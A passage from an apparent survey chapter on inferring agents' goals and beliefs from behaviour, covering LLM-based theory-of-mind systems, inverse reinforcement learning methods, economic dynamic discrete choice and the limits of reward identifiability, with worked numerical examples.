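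Their alternative, BIP-ALM, uses the posterior above but replaces the planner with a small language model that estimates how likely each action is, given a goal and a belief. It also tracks beliefs about each object separately, so with eight objects and ten possible places, it has to cover only 80 pairs of object and place instead of 100 million arrangements.

*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results on the same benchmark. The table combines these with the original results.

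| Observer | Belief questions | Goal questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 88.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4V answering directly | 55.3% | 34.7% | 44.0% |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 80.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.4 answering directly | 98.0% | 49.7% | 73.8% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.7% | 69.3% | 83.0% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 99.7% | 90.3% | 95.0% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7% | 91.3% | 95.5% |

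GPT-5.4 infers beliefs about as well as people do, but it infers goals no better than chance. Its average score could hide consistent mistakes on some types of question, as GPT-4V's did. Newer models may do better.

AutoToM and PIP-ToM are hybrids in which a language model supplies parts of a Bayesian calculation. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the language model extracts the events from a story, proposes a few values for each unknown, and estimates every probability in the posterior. The system begins with as few unknowns as possible. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another unknown, such as a goal, or considers an earlier event.

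In one AutoToM example, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model includes only the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes, and gives a 50% probability that she believes they are fresh. AutoToM then adds her goal and her action to the model, because using the roses is evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

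Across five benchmarks, AutoToM averaged 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 82.7% when people specified the structure of each model. One weakness is that AutoToM stops when its confidence is high, which can happen even when its answer is wrong. It also depends heavily on the language model's probability estimates. On MuMA-ToM, a benchmark about social interactions, Liao and colleagues found that a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 48% when answering directly but 38% when used inside AutoToM.

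PIP-ToM addresses a different error, letting the agent's inferred beliefs depend on events that only the observer saw. It keeps a separate record of what each person saw, heard and did, and adjusts the underlying model's scores using only evidence relevant to the question. In a controlled test, Liao and colleagues moved objects while a character wasn't looking. Without the separate records, the system always gave the object's true location but identified the character's belief only 22% of the time, compared with 99% when it used the records.

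The 95% on MMToM-QA is harder to interpret. Better vision may explain part of PIP-ToM's lead over GPT-5.4 answering directly. It doesn't explain the difference between PIP-ToM and AutoToM, because both worked from the same extracted list of events. PIP-ToM also uses rules adapted to each benchmark, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that its adjusted scores are not necessarily accurate probabilities.

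Alternatively, the language model can write the planning problem and a conventional program can do the calculation. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the original food-truck scenes and several other tasks. Its system, built on the fairly small Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched people's judgments better than OpenAI's much larger o3 did. The match was significantly worse when the language model wrote the same planning problem but also estimated the final answer itself, which suggests that the explicit Bayesian calculation helped. A language model can also replace the planner. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses one to predict what a person would do under each candidate goal and compares this with what they did.

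### Finding the goals a user leaves out

Benchmarks with two possible answers make the observer's task easier by supplying the hypotheses. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) required language models to find the goals themselves. It used 500 planning problems, such as stacking blocks or directing satellites, to simulate users. Each user wanted several conditions to hold but told a robot only some of them, and also had false beliefs about the starting situation. The language model saw the incomplete list of goals, the true starting situation, what the user believed it to be, and the plan the user expected the robot to follow. It had to name everything the user wanted.

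The best of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, found 75% of the hidden goals in problems about planetary rovers and 55% in problems about satellites. But it identified exactly the full set of hidden goals in only 56% of the rover problems and 15% of the satellite problems. These are small open models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

None of the models asked a question without being told to. The researchers then told them to ask, with another language model answering as the user. Gemma-4-26B improved in all five types of problem, from 18% to 55% in block-stacking. Qwen improved in only two and got worse in two others, partly because it began to add goals that the user didn't have. The simulated user sometimes listed all its goals and sometimes gave false information, so this wasn't a realistic test of conversation.

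An observer who sees only the plan may be unable to avoid some errors. If the quickest way to put block A on block B involves first moving block C to the table, the plan fits both a user who wants C on the table and one who doesn't care where C goes.

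## Inverse reinforcement learning: recovering a reward function

The observers described so far mostly chose from a short list, such as three letters in a maze or six ways to rank three food trucks. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer instead infers a whole reward function, which could assign any number to any state. Even the nine-square neighbourhood has nine unknown numbers, and so infinitely many candidate reward functions.

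To keep this manageable, most methods describe each state by a set of features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + … + θₖfₖ(s) = θ·f(s)

For a driver, the features might include which lane the car is in and how close the next car is. The observer supplies the features and the algorithm computes the weights θ. A few weights can define the reward for millions of states, including states on roads the driver has never used.

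Engineers wanted to infer reward functions from behaviour because they often can't write them by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) remark that they can drive competently but can't say exactly how a good driver trades off speed, following distance and lane changes. Copying an expert's movements doesn't solve the problem, because the traffic is different on every trip.

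### The conditions that a reward must meet

Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The simplest takes as its input an MDP without a reward function and the agent's complete policy, which it assumes to be optimal. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy, P_a the matrix for some other action a, and I the identity matrix. If rewards depend only on the state, the values of the states under the policy are (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. The policy is optimal if, in every state, the agent's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to:

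(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

These conditions are linear in the unknown rewards, so a computer can handle them with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

A corridor has three squares with rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ from left to right. Someone always steps right until they reach the end, then stays there. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, this behaviour is optimal if r₃ ≥ r₂ and 0.9r₃ + 0.1r₂ ≥ r₁. The rewards (0, 0, 1), (0.5, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0) all satisfy these conditions.

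Ng and Russell choose among the solutions by maximising a margin, the gap in value between the agent's action and the next best one, summed over all states. They subtract a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards, on the view that smaller rewards are simpler, and cap the size of each reward. In the corridor the margin is 3.8r₃ − 1.8r₂ − 2r₁. If the cap is 1 and λ = 3, only r₃ can add more to the margin than to the penalty, so the rewards are 0, 0 and 1. If λ = 1, they are −1, −1 and 1. The observer's choice of λ therefore determines whether the walker seems to be indifferent to the first two squares or to dislike them.

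Ng and Russell also gave a feature-based version for large state spaces and one that needs only sample trajectories instead of the full policy. All three versions assume optimal behaviour. In their review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) repeat the common criticism that margin methods treat the expert's behaviour as clearly better than every alternative. Real experts make mistakes, and they care about things that the features leave out.

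### Doing as well as the expert without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng changed the aim. They wanted a policy that performs as well as the expert's, whatever the expert's reward function is. Their method relies on a policy's feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that the policy produces on average:

μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗf(sₜ)]

Because the reward is θ·f(s), the value of a policy is θ·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same reward under any weights. The input is a set of recorded trajectories, from which the algorithm estimates the expert's feature expectations. It then works as follows:

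1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is very small, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

The output is a collection of policies. A person can pick one, or the apprentice can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that make the average match the expert. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds. They also proved that the apprentice's shortfall grows only in proportion to the gap between the true reward and a weighted sum of the features.

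Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a simulated car on a busy motorway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm produced a recognisable imitation of each. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. In another, the driver went off the road on the right and came back onto it to hit cars in the right lane. The driver spent 6% of the time in collisions in both styles, but the learned weights distinguished wanting to hit cars from not caring about hitting them. When the driver ignored the other cars, the weight on collisions was close to zero and the weight on the middle lane was large. When the driver aimed for them, collisions had the largest weight of the six features reported.

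However, Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm is not guaranteed to recover the true reward function, and that the weights only tend to make intuitive sense. That is enough for building an apprentice, but not for learning what the expert wants. Many different policies can also match the same feature expectations. If average speed were the only feature, an apprentice could match a steady driver by driving slowly on some days and fast on others.

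### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a principled way to choose among these possibilities. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Of all the distributions over paths that match the expert's average feature counts, they choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would favour some paths for reasons that the data don't support. When actions have certain outcomes, the chosen distribution is

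P(τ) ∝ exp(θ·f(τ))

Here τ is a whole path and f(τ) gives the total of each feature along it. The formula applies the Boltzmann choice rule to paths instead of single actions, with β absorbed into the weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The algorithm looks for the weights that make the observed paths most probable. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is the observed average feature counts minus the counts that the model expects:

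∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(τ|θ)f(τ)

Suppose a driver has two routes to work. The longer is 4 km with no left turns, and the shorter is 3 km with two. She takes the longer one on eight days out of ten, so she averages 3.8 km and 0.4 left turns. With both weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of one half, which averages 3.5 km and one left turn. The gradient is the difference between her averages and the model's, +0.3 for distance and −0.6 for left turns. The table shows the effect of adding the gradient to the weights, then repeating the calculation once.

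| | Weight per km | Weight per left turn | Probability of the longer route | Expected km | Expected left turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% | 3.50 | 1.00 |
| After one step | 0.30 | −0.60 | 82% | 3.82 | 0.36 |
| After two steps | 0.28 | −0.56 | 80% | 3.80 | 0.39 |

The model now predicts her choices well, but the positive weight on distance implies that she enjoys a longer drive, which is probably wrong. She may dislike distance but dislike left turns much more. Her trips on other roads could help us estimate the two weights separately.

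A city has too many paths to list, so the algorithm works from one road segment to the next. A backward pass from the destination adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the routes from each segment to the destination, which gives the probability of each turn. A forward pass from the start uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of times the driver uses each segment.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 segments and described each path by 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

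| Model | Average share of the route's distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann rule at each turn | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The 78.8% is a share of distance, although Rawat and Rust describe it as correctly predicting nearly 80% of paths. The model got only about half of the trips almost entirely right. Most of the improvement over predicting the fastest route came from learning a reward function at all, since the Boltzmann rule did nearly as well at picking a single route. Maximum entropy had a clearer advantage in assigning probabilities. It typically gave the driver's actual route almost three times the probability that the Boltzmann rule did.

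The two models differ because the Boltzmann rule divides probability among the options at each junction, while maximum entropy divides it among whole paths. Suppose three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The Boltzmann rule gives the separate path 50% and the other two 25% each, and these percentages can change for the trip back. Maximum entropy gives each path a third. Ziebart and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one when the routes are distinct. But if the two overlapping paths differ only in which side of a small park they go round, most people would call them one route, and it is then better to give the separate path 50%.

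A more serious problem is that the 2008 method overvalues lucky results when outcomes are uncertain, because it multiplies the exponentiated reward of each path by the probability of its outcomes. For example, an agent might choose between a sure reward of 2 and a 10% chance of 10. The gamble is worth only 1 on average, but under the 2008 formula the agent is about 300 times as likely to take it. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 with "causal entropy", which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. Under the corrected rule, the agent is 2.7 times as likely to take the sure reward as the gamble.

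Researchers have since applied the approach on a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust report that a Google Maps team fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%.

### A probability for every reward function

The methods above return one set of weights, or a few, without indicating how uncertain they are. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead compute a posterior over reward functions from a prior and the expert's recorded states and actions. The likelihood is the Boltzmann rule applied to each action, as in the inverse-planning models. The algorithm cannot score infinitely many reward functions, so it samples them with a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. For the driver with two routes, the sampled reward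 functions would rank the longer route higher, but some would reward distance and others would penalize it.

This framework also makes the assumptions of other methods explicit. Rawat and Rust note that Ng and Russell's margin method amounts to finding the most probable reward function under a prior that makes most rewards likely to be zero. That prior explains the answer of 0, 0, 1 in the corridor. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that most earlier IRL algorithms also amount to finding the most probable reward function, with different priors and likelihoods.

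The original algorithm's main weakness is the amount of computation it needs, because it has to solve a planning problem for each reward function it visits. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces this computation by sampling Q-values instead of reward functions. Computing a reward from Q-values takes little more than a subtraction, whereas computing Q-values from a reward requires planning. The method scales better than the original and also works with continuous states.

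### Rewards from a contest between networks

Neural networks can replace hand-written features, but each change to the reward still requires more planning. Adversarial methods train two networks, a discriminator and a learner, against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner gets a reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. These methods need only samples of behaviour, not a model of the transition probabilities.

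In the original version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016), the discriminator's output mixes what the expert wants with how the training environment works. Adversarial IRL (AIRL, 2018) splits that output into a reward and a term for the future value of each state. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. The policy from GAIL failed completely, but an ant trained with AIRL's reward learned to crawl. The proof that AIRL recovers the reward, up to a constant, assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that rewards depend only on the state. When these assumptions don't hold, the split is approximate.

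### The same problem in economics

Economists had been estimating reward functions from sequences of choices since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. In the standard model, due to John Rust, an agent's reward for action a in state s is r(s,a) + ε(a). The agent knows ε(a), which might reflect a headache or an errand, and always takes the best action. The observer doesn't know ε(a), so the agent's choices look random.

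If ε follows a particular bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, with scale σ, the observer should expect exactly the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/σ. The value of a state becomes

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

With σ = 1, a choice between two options worth 8.1 each is worth 8.79, because the agent can take whichever turns out better at the time. The inverse-planning models and Ramachandran and Amir's method leave out this extra value, since they treat a surprising action as an error. Causal-entropy IRL includes it, which makes it mathematically almost the same as Rust's model.

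Rawat and Rust conclude that both traditions combine an outer search, which adjusts the reward function to fit the data, with an inner calculation of how an agent with that reward would behave. Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm repeats the inner calculation in full for every trial reward. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller's 1993 shortcut is faster but less precise. It estimates from the data how often people choose each action in each state, then uses those frequencies to compute the values.

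The disagreement over randomness affects how the recovered reward function should be used. If the driver takes the shorter route two days in ten, a navigation app that corrects her helps her if she is making a mistake but is a nuisance if she has an errand on those days. Her choices fit both explanations equally well. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) applies the economists' interpretation to drivers in a large Brazilian city and derives maximum-entropy IRL as a special case.

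Economists also use the reward function to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so its history offers little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated what Danish car owners want and then simulated other tax rates. It found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could raise revenue, cut carbon dioxide emissions and leave most citizens better off.

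All these predictions also depend on what people believe. The usual assumption is rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the true probabilities. An economist can then estimate those probabilities from the data and solve for the reward. Methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without modelling the probabilities, make the same assumption implicitly.

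If the reward is known, researchers can infer beliefs from behaviour instead. A professional tennis player who is serving presumably wants to win the game, so economists can set the reward at 1 for winning it and 0 for losing. They can then use the directions in which the player serves at each score to infer how likely the player thinks each serve is to succeed. Rawat and Rust report that a 2025 study of this kind attributed servers' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs. The food-truck model inferred desires and beliefs together, but it allowed only a few possibilities for each. When the reward function is unrestricted, economists usually have to fix either the reward or the beliefs to estimate the other.

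### Readable rewards and competing values

A reward function with millions of parameters may predict behaviour well without helping a reader understand what the agent wants. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the reward function as a computer program, which people can inspect and correct. An evolutionary search improves the program by comparing it with the expert's trajectories. The resulting rewards trained strong policies in tests on simulated robots, instruction-following in grid worlds and tasks on Android phones. But the program is still only one possible explanation of the behaviour, and its sensible variable names may lead readers to trust it more than they should.

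In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) give each moral or practical value its own reward function and describe an agent's "value system" as the weights it puts on those values. Their method uses demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories to learn both what each value means in a given setting and how much each agent cares about it. They tested it in simulations of firefighting and of route choice on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. Correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn in the route-choice simulation. For example, if the fastest road is usually also the cleanest, a driver who takes it reveals little about whether she cares about speed or cleanliness.

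### Someone has to mark out the agent

Every method in this section starts with data that someone has already organised. Ziebart and colleagues knew which GPS traces came from taxis, defined states as road segments and actions as turns, and split the recordings into trips. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) points out that IRL cannot organise the data itself, because it needs labelled observation-action pairs from an agent that someone has already identified. The paper asks how an observer without those labels would know that an apple falling off a table didn't want to fall.

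One proposal resembles the simulation theory of how people understand one another. An AI system that has learned one task looks for parts of its surroundings that it can predict by assuming something there perceives, values and chooses much as it does. Researchers trained one agent to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid and another to reach an edge of the grid. They then used the food collector's networks as the starting point for a system that watched the second agent alongside a randomly moving decoy. The system was not told which was which or what actions the agent took. It learned to reach the edge far more reliably than a random walker, and nearly as well as the agent it had watched.

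This is a small demonstration, with one real agent, one decoy and a starting network that the researchers chose for its similarity to the target. A decoy that moves at random is also easy to reject. A falling apple or a river looks much more like something with a goal, because it follows a regular path to a predictable end.

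## Why the same behaviour fits many goals and beliefs

An observer may be unable to work out what an agent wants even after watching it long enough to know its policy, knowing how the world responds to every action, and correctly believing that the agent is rational. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out, and behavioural data usually wouldn't. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal behaviour reveals the costs that a controller is minimising.

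The simplest difficulty arises when an agent gets the same reward for everything. Every policy is then optimal, including the one the observer saw. This is why a reward of zero everywhere fitted the walker in the corridor, and why indifference fits any record of purchases. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no further evidence can rule out indifference. An indifferent agent may happen to act exactly like one that wants something, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would misjudge the second agent. Amin and Singh let their algorithm return any answer for an indifferent agent. This is a minor limitation, because people rarely study an agent unless they already think it wants something. The difficulty disappears if the agent follows the Boltzmann rule, since indifference would then make it choose at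 random.

Amin and Singh set aside two other differences as superficial. Multiplying every reward by 100 is like counting in cents instead of dollars. Adding the same amount to every reward gives the agent the same bonus whatever it does. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, notes that adding a constant is harmless only if the agent cannot control how long it collects rewards. The woman's walk, for example, ends at the café. If the reward for every step were 2 higher, going straight there would be worth 13.5, but wandering around the neighbourhood for ever would be worth 20.

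### Potential shaping

Other changes to the reward function are harder to spot. A cat can move between two rooms, A and B, through a flap. At each step it either stays where it is or goes to the other room. It gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in B, where there is a fire, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Now assign each room s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for a step from s to s′ as follows:

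R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 5, the rewards look completely different:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q-value | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 5.5 | 10 | 10 |
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B to B | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| B to A | 0 | −5 | 9 | 4 |

In the original version, the cat likes being by the fire. In the shaped version, it loves arriving there, gets little from staying and hates leaving. Yet under both versions, the step that ends in B is worth exactly 1 more than the alternative from either room, so a perfect planner always takes it and a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time.

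The cat's choices don't change because an equal penalty cancels every bonus. Arriving in B adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the cat's reward. Its next step, wherever it goes, subtracts 5, which is worth 4.5 when discounted back to the time of arrival. Over a whole lifetime, the bonuses and penalties cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting room, which the cat's choices can't affect.

An observer who assumes that the reward depends only on the room where a step ends can reject the shaped version, because it gives 5.5 for some steps into B and 0.5 for others. But behaviour doesn't support that assumption, and some agents enjoy arriving in a room more than being in it.

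### What optimal and noisy choices determine

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out exactly which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. Optimal behaviour leaves the most reward functions possible. Whatever values we assign to the states, we can choose rewards so that the agent's actions achieve those values. All other actions can fall short by any amount, so a cat that always goes to the fire may prefer it slightly or enormously.

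Mistakes narrow down the possible rewards, because a Boltzmann agent makes fewer of them when the difference in reward is larger. If the fire is worth 2 per step instead of 1, the cat with β = 1 chooses it 88% of the time instead of 73%. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the observer knows β, the rewards are ambiguous only up to potential shaping and how the reward for an action is divided among its possible outcomes. If the observer doesn't know β, the scale of the rewards is also ambiguous.

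Cao and colleagues explain the first freedom by counting. They attach rewards to states and actions, and assume an agent that follows the causal-entropy version of the Boltzmann rule. In the nine-square neighbourhood there are 36 rewards to find, one for each of four actions in each square. The policy supplies only 27 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in a square must add up to 1. That leaves nine free numbers, which are the values of the nine squares. For any values v(s) one cares to choose, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π:

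r(s,a) = log π(a|s)/β + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions, where behaviour also doesn't determine the rewards of situations that the agent never gets into.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) presents a remedy from economics, due to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. It assumes that the reward for one "anchor" action is known in every state, for instance that staying at home is always worth zero. The other rewards can then be inferred from behaviour. But if staying at home is worth more on some days than on others, the estimates of all the other rewards will be wrong too.

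More data can't change the relative probabilities of reward functions that fit it equally well. The same limit applies to audits that try to recover a language model's objective from its behaviour.

### When the ambiguity matters

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Abbeel and Ng's apprentice matched the expert despite it, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that it matters mainly when the aim is to understand a person's intentions. Under a precise test from Skalse and colleagues, the ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. These reward functions nearly always do so when the use is to compute an optimal policy for the same environment.

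Changing the environment can help distinguish between goals that fit the same behaviour. Suppose a rat always presses a lever that delivers food. It may want the food, or it may like pressing levers. As long as every press brings food, the rat gets the same reward at every step under either explanation. If someone disconnects the lever so that presses no longer bring food, only a rat that likes pressing has a reason to continue.

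The rat can illustrate the second freedom, which is how an action's reward is divided among its outcomes. Suppose the lever delivers food half the time. The rat may get a reward of 2 from food and 0 from a failed press, 1 from either outcome, or 0 from food and 2 from a failed press. A press is worth 1 on average in each case, so the rat's behaviour is the same.

Other kinds of data may not help. Skalse and colleagues also consider an observer who can ask the agent to compare any two stretches of behaviour, and who sees how often it prefers each. These preferences determine the reward of every step that can happen. But if the lever always works, no comparison will include a press without food, so the reward of that step remains unknown.

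Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on outcomes, then wherever the transition probabilities in the new environment differ from the old ones, however slightly, the expected rewards there could be anything. Suppose the lever's success rate falls from 50% to 49%. If a rat's reward is 101 for food and −99 for a failed press, its expected reward from pressing falls from 1 to −1, so it stops pressing.

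The example also shows that a small change in the odds matters this much only if the rewards are enormous and nearly cancel out. Despite the theorem, an observer who can put a reasonable limit on the size of the rewards can therefore still make predictions about a slightly different environment. Such a limit doesn't help with the disconnected lever, where the odds go from certain success to certain failure.

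### Experiments in more than one environment

Disconnecting the lever is also the obvious way to find out what the rat wants. Cao and colleagues show how much such experiments can reveal. For a small example, suppose the observer attaches the four rewards in the table to the cat's actions (pushing the flap or staying put) instead of to where it ends up. The flap then jams, so that the cat can still leave B but can't get back in.

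The two explanations predicted the same behaviour while the flap worked, but they predict opposite choices now that it is jammed. Under the original rewards, the cat stays by the fire, because staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 9. Under the shaped rewards, staying is worth 5 and leaving is worth 44.5, so the cat leaves, stands in A and collects 5.5 each time it pushes the jammed flap.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward function, up to a constant, if their transition probabilities or discount factors differ in the right way. The working flap and the jammed flap meet this condition. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a pair of environments is not enough if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second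 can produce the same reward in both.

Amin and Singh study perfectly optimal agents, whose choices reveal less, and let the observer design the environments. If the observer can set any transition probabilities, the procedure has two stages:

1. Offer the agent a choice between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. Each round halves the number of candidates.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at a 30% chance of the best state, the reward of the state in question is 30% of the way from the worst to the best.

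The second stage tests all the states at once. Each round halves the remaining uncertainty, so ten rounds measure every reward to within about a thousandth of the range. If rewards depend only on the state, this recovers the reward function up to its scale and an added constant.

A real experimenter can't move an animal from one state to another at will, but can build walls. Amin and Singh simulated an agent in mazes on a ten-by-ten grid, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes, the largest error was about 0.97 with the better of two random methods for choosing mazes, and 0.27 when an algorithm picked each maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. Most of the improvement therefore came from using many mazes, rather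 than from choosing them carefully.

These simulated agents were optimal, and the observer saw what they would do from every square. More importantly, their rewards never changed. A real rat may be hungrier on Tuesday than on Monday, so an observer watching on both days would be combining evidence about two different reward functions. The results also assume that the observer knows how the agent plans. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that without this knowledge, the same behaviour may come from different goals pursued with different errors.

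### Two world models that fit all the data

Even the lever test depends on what the rat believes. If the rat keeps pressing, it may like pressing or it may still expect food. As with the student and the food trucks, an observer who is wrong about the rat's beliefs will also be wrong about its goal.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can learn from an agent's behaviour when its goal is known but its beliefs are not. The agent is an AI system with a world model, which represents what causes what, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility under that model. The observer has unlimited data on the results of every decision, including their utility. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer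 has watched the agent.

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an agent chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and wants as many patients as possible to get well. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, which is good in 40% of patients. The agent then has to treat patients taking a second drug that gives all of them good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the original data equally well but lead to different treatments for the new patients.

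| | Get well on treatment 0 | Get well on treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, under model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, under model 2 | 80% | 40% |

The original data show the treatments' effects only for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was good anyway. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were good. If treatment 1 would work for none of them and treatment 0 for all, then treatment 0 would work for 80% of all patients and treatment 1 for 40%. If the reverse is true, treatment 1 would work for 100% and treatment 0 for 20%. The observer can't tell which of these outcomes the agent expects.

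### What the observer can still predict

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem generalises this reasoning to cases where someone fixes a variable at a known value, as the second drug does. The observer can rule out a decision if and only if its best possible result in the new environment is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. Neither treatment meets this condition in the example. But if more than two-thirds of the original patients had had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would have done better than treatment 0 even in its worst case, and the observer could have predicted the agent's choice without knowing its world model.

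An agent is therefore more predictable the more often the new conditions occurred in the old environment. Watching it in several environments, or knowing something about the causes at work, can narrow the possibilities further. At the other extreme, if the agent learns that something affecting blood pressure will change, but not how, the observer can't rule out any possibilities, however much data there is.

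The other assumptions also affect how much the observer can infer. In the example, treatment 1 can be worse than treatment 0 by at most 40 percentage points. The limit rises to 55 if the agent's probabilities may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions). It rises to 64 if the agent pursues a substitute for health that is present in at least 90% of the patients who are actually healthy. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent's goal relates to the measured outcome, the limit is 100, so the data are useless for this purpose.

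All these limits concern what an observer can infer with certainty, and they allow for every world model that fits, including very contrived ones. An observer who considers some models more plausible than others can still say that one treatment is more likely to be chosen, but that judgment depends on the observer's prior.

Some beliefs are hard to infer even in the familiar environment, because they concern what would have happened to the same person in other circumstances. Bellot and colleagues say that an agent believes a decision is fair if it thinks the person would have done equally well as a member of a different group. Suppose that 70% of the women in some situation do well. The agent may believe that none of these women would have done well as men, that all of them would, or anything in between. Behaviour never narrows this range, which always includes the belief that being men would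 have made no difference. An observer therefore can't establish that the agent thinks its decisions are unfair, or even that it thinks they are close to fair.

The paper's introduction makes the same claim about harm, but its results on harm are less negative. A decision harms a patient if the patient would have been better off under the alternative. An agent that knows the two success rates among the original patients must believe that giving everyone treatment 0 instead of treatment 1 would harm at least 20% of them, because treatment 1 works for that many more. (The paper prints a different lower limit, but that must be a mistake, since it would make harm certain even if both treatments cured everyone.) The agent may believe that giving everyone treatment 1 instead of treatment 0 would harm nobody, or that it would harm as many as 40% of patients.

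## What happens when the observed agent is not rational

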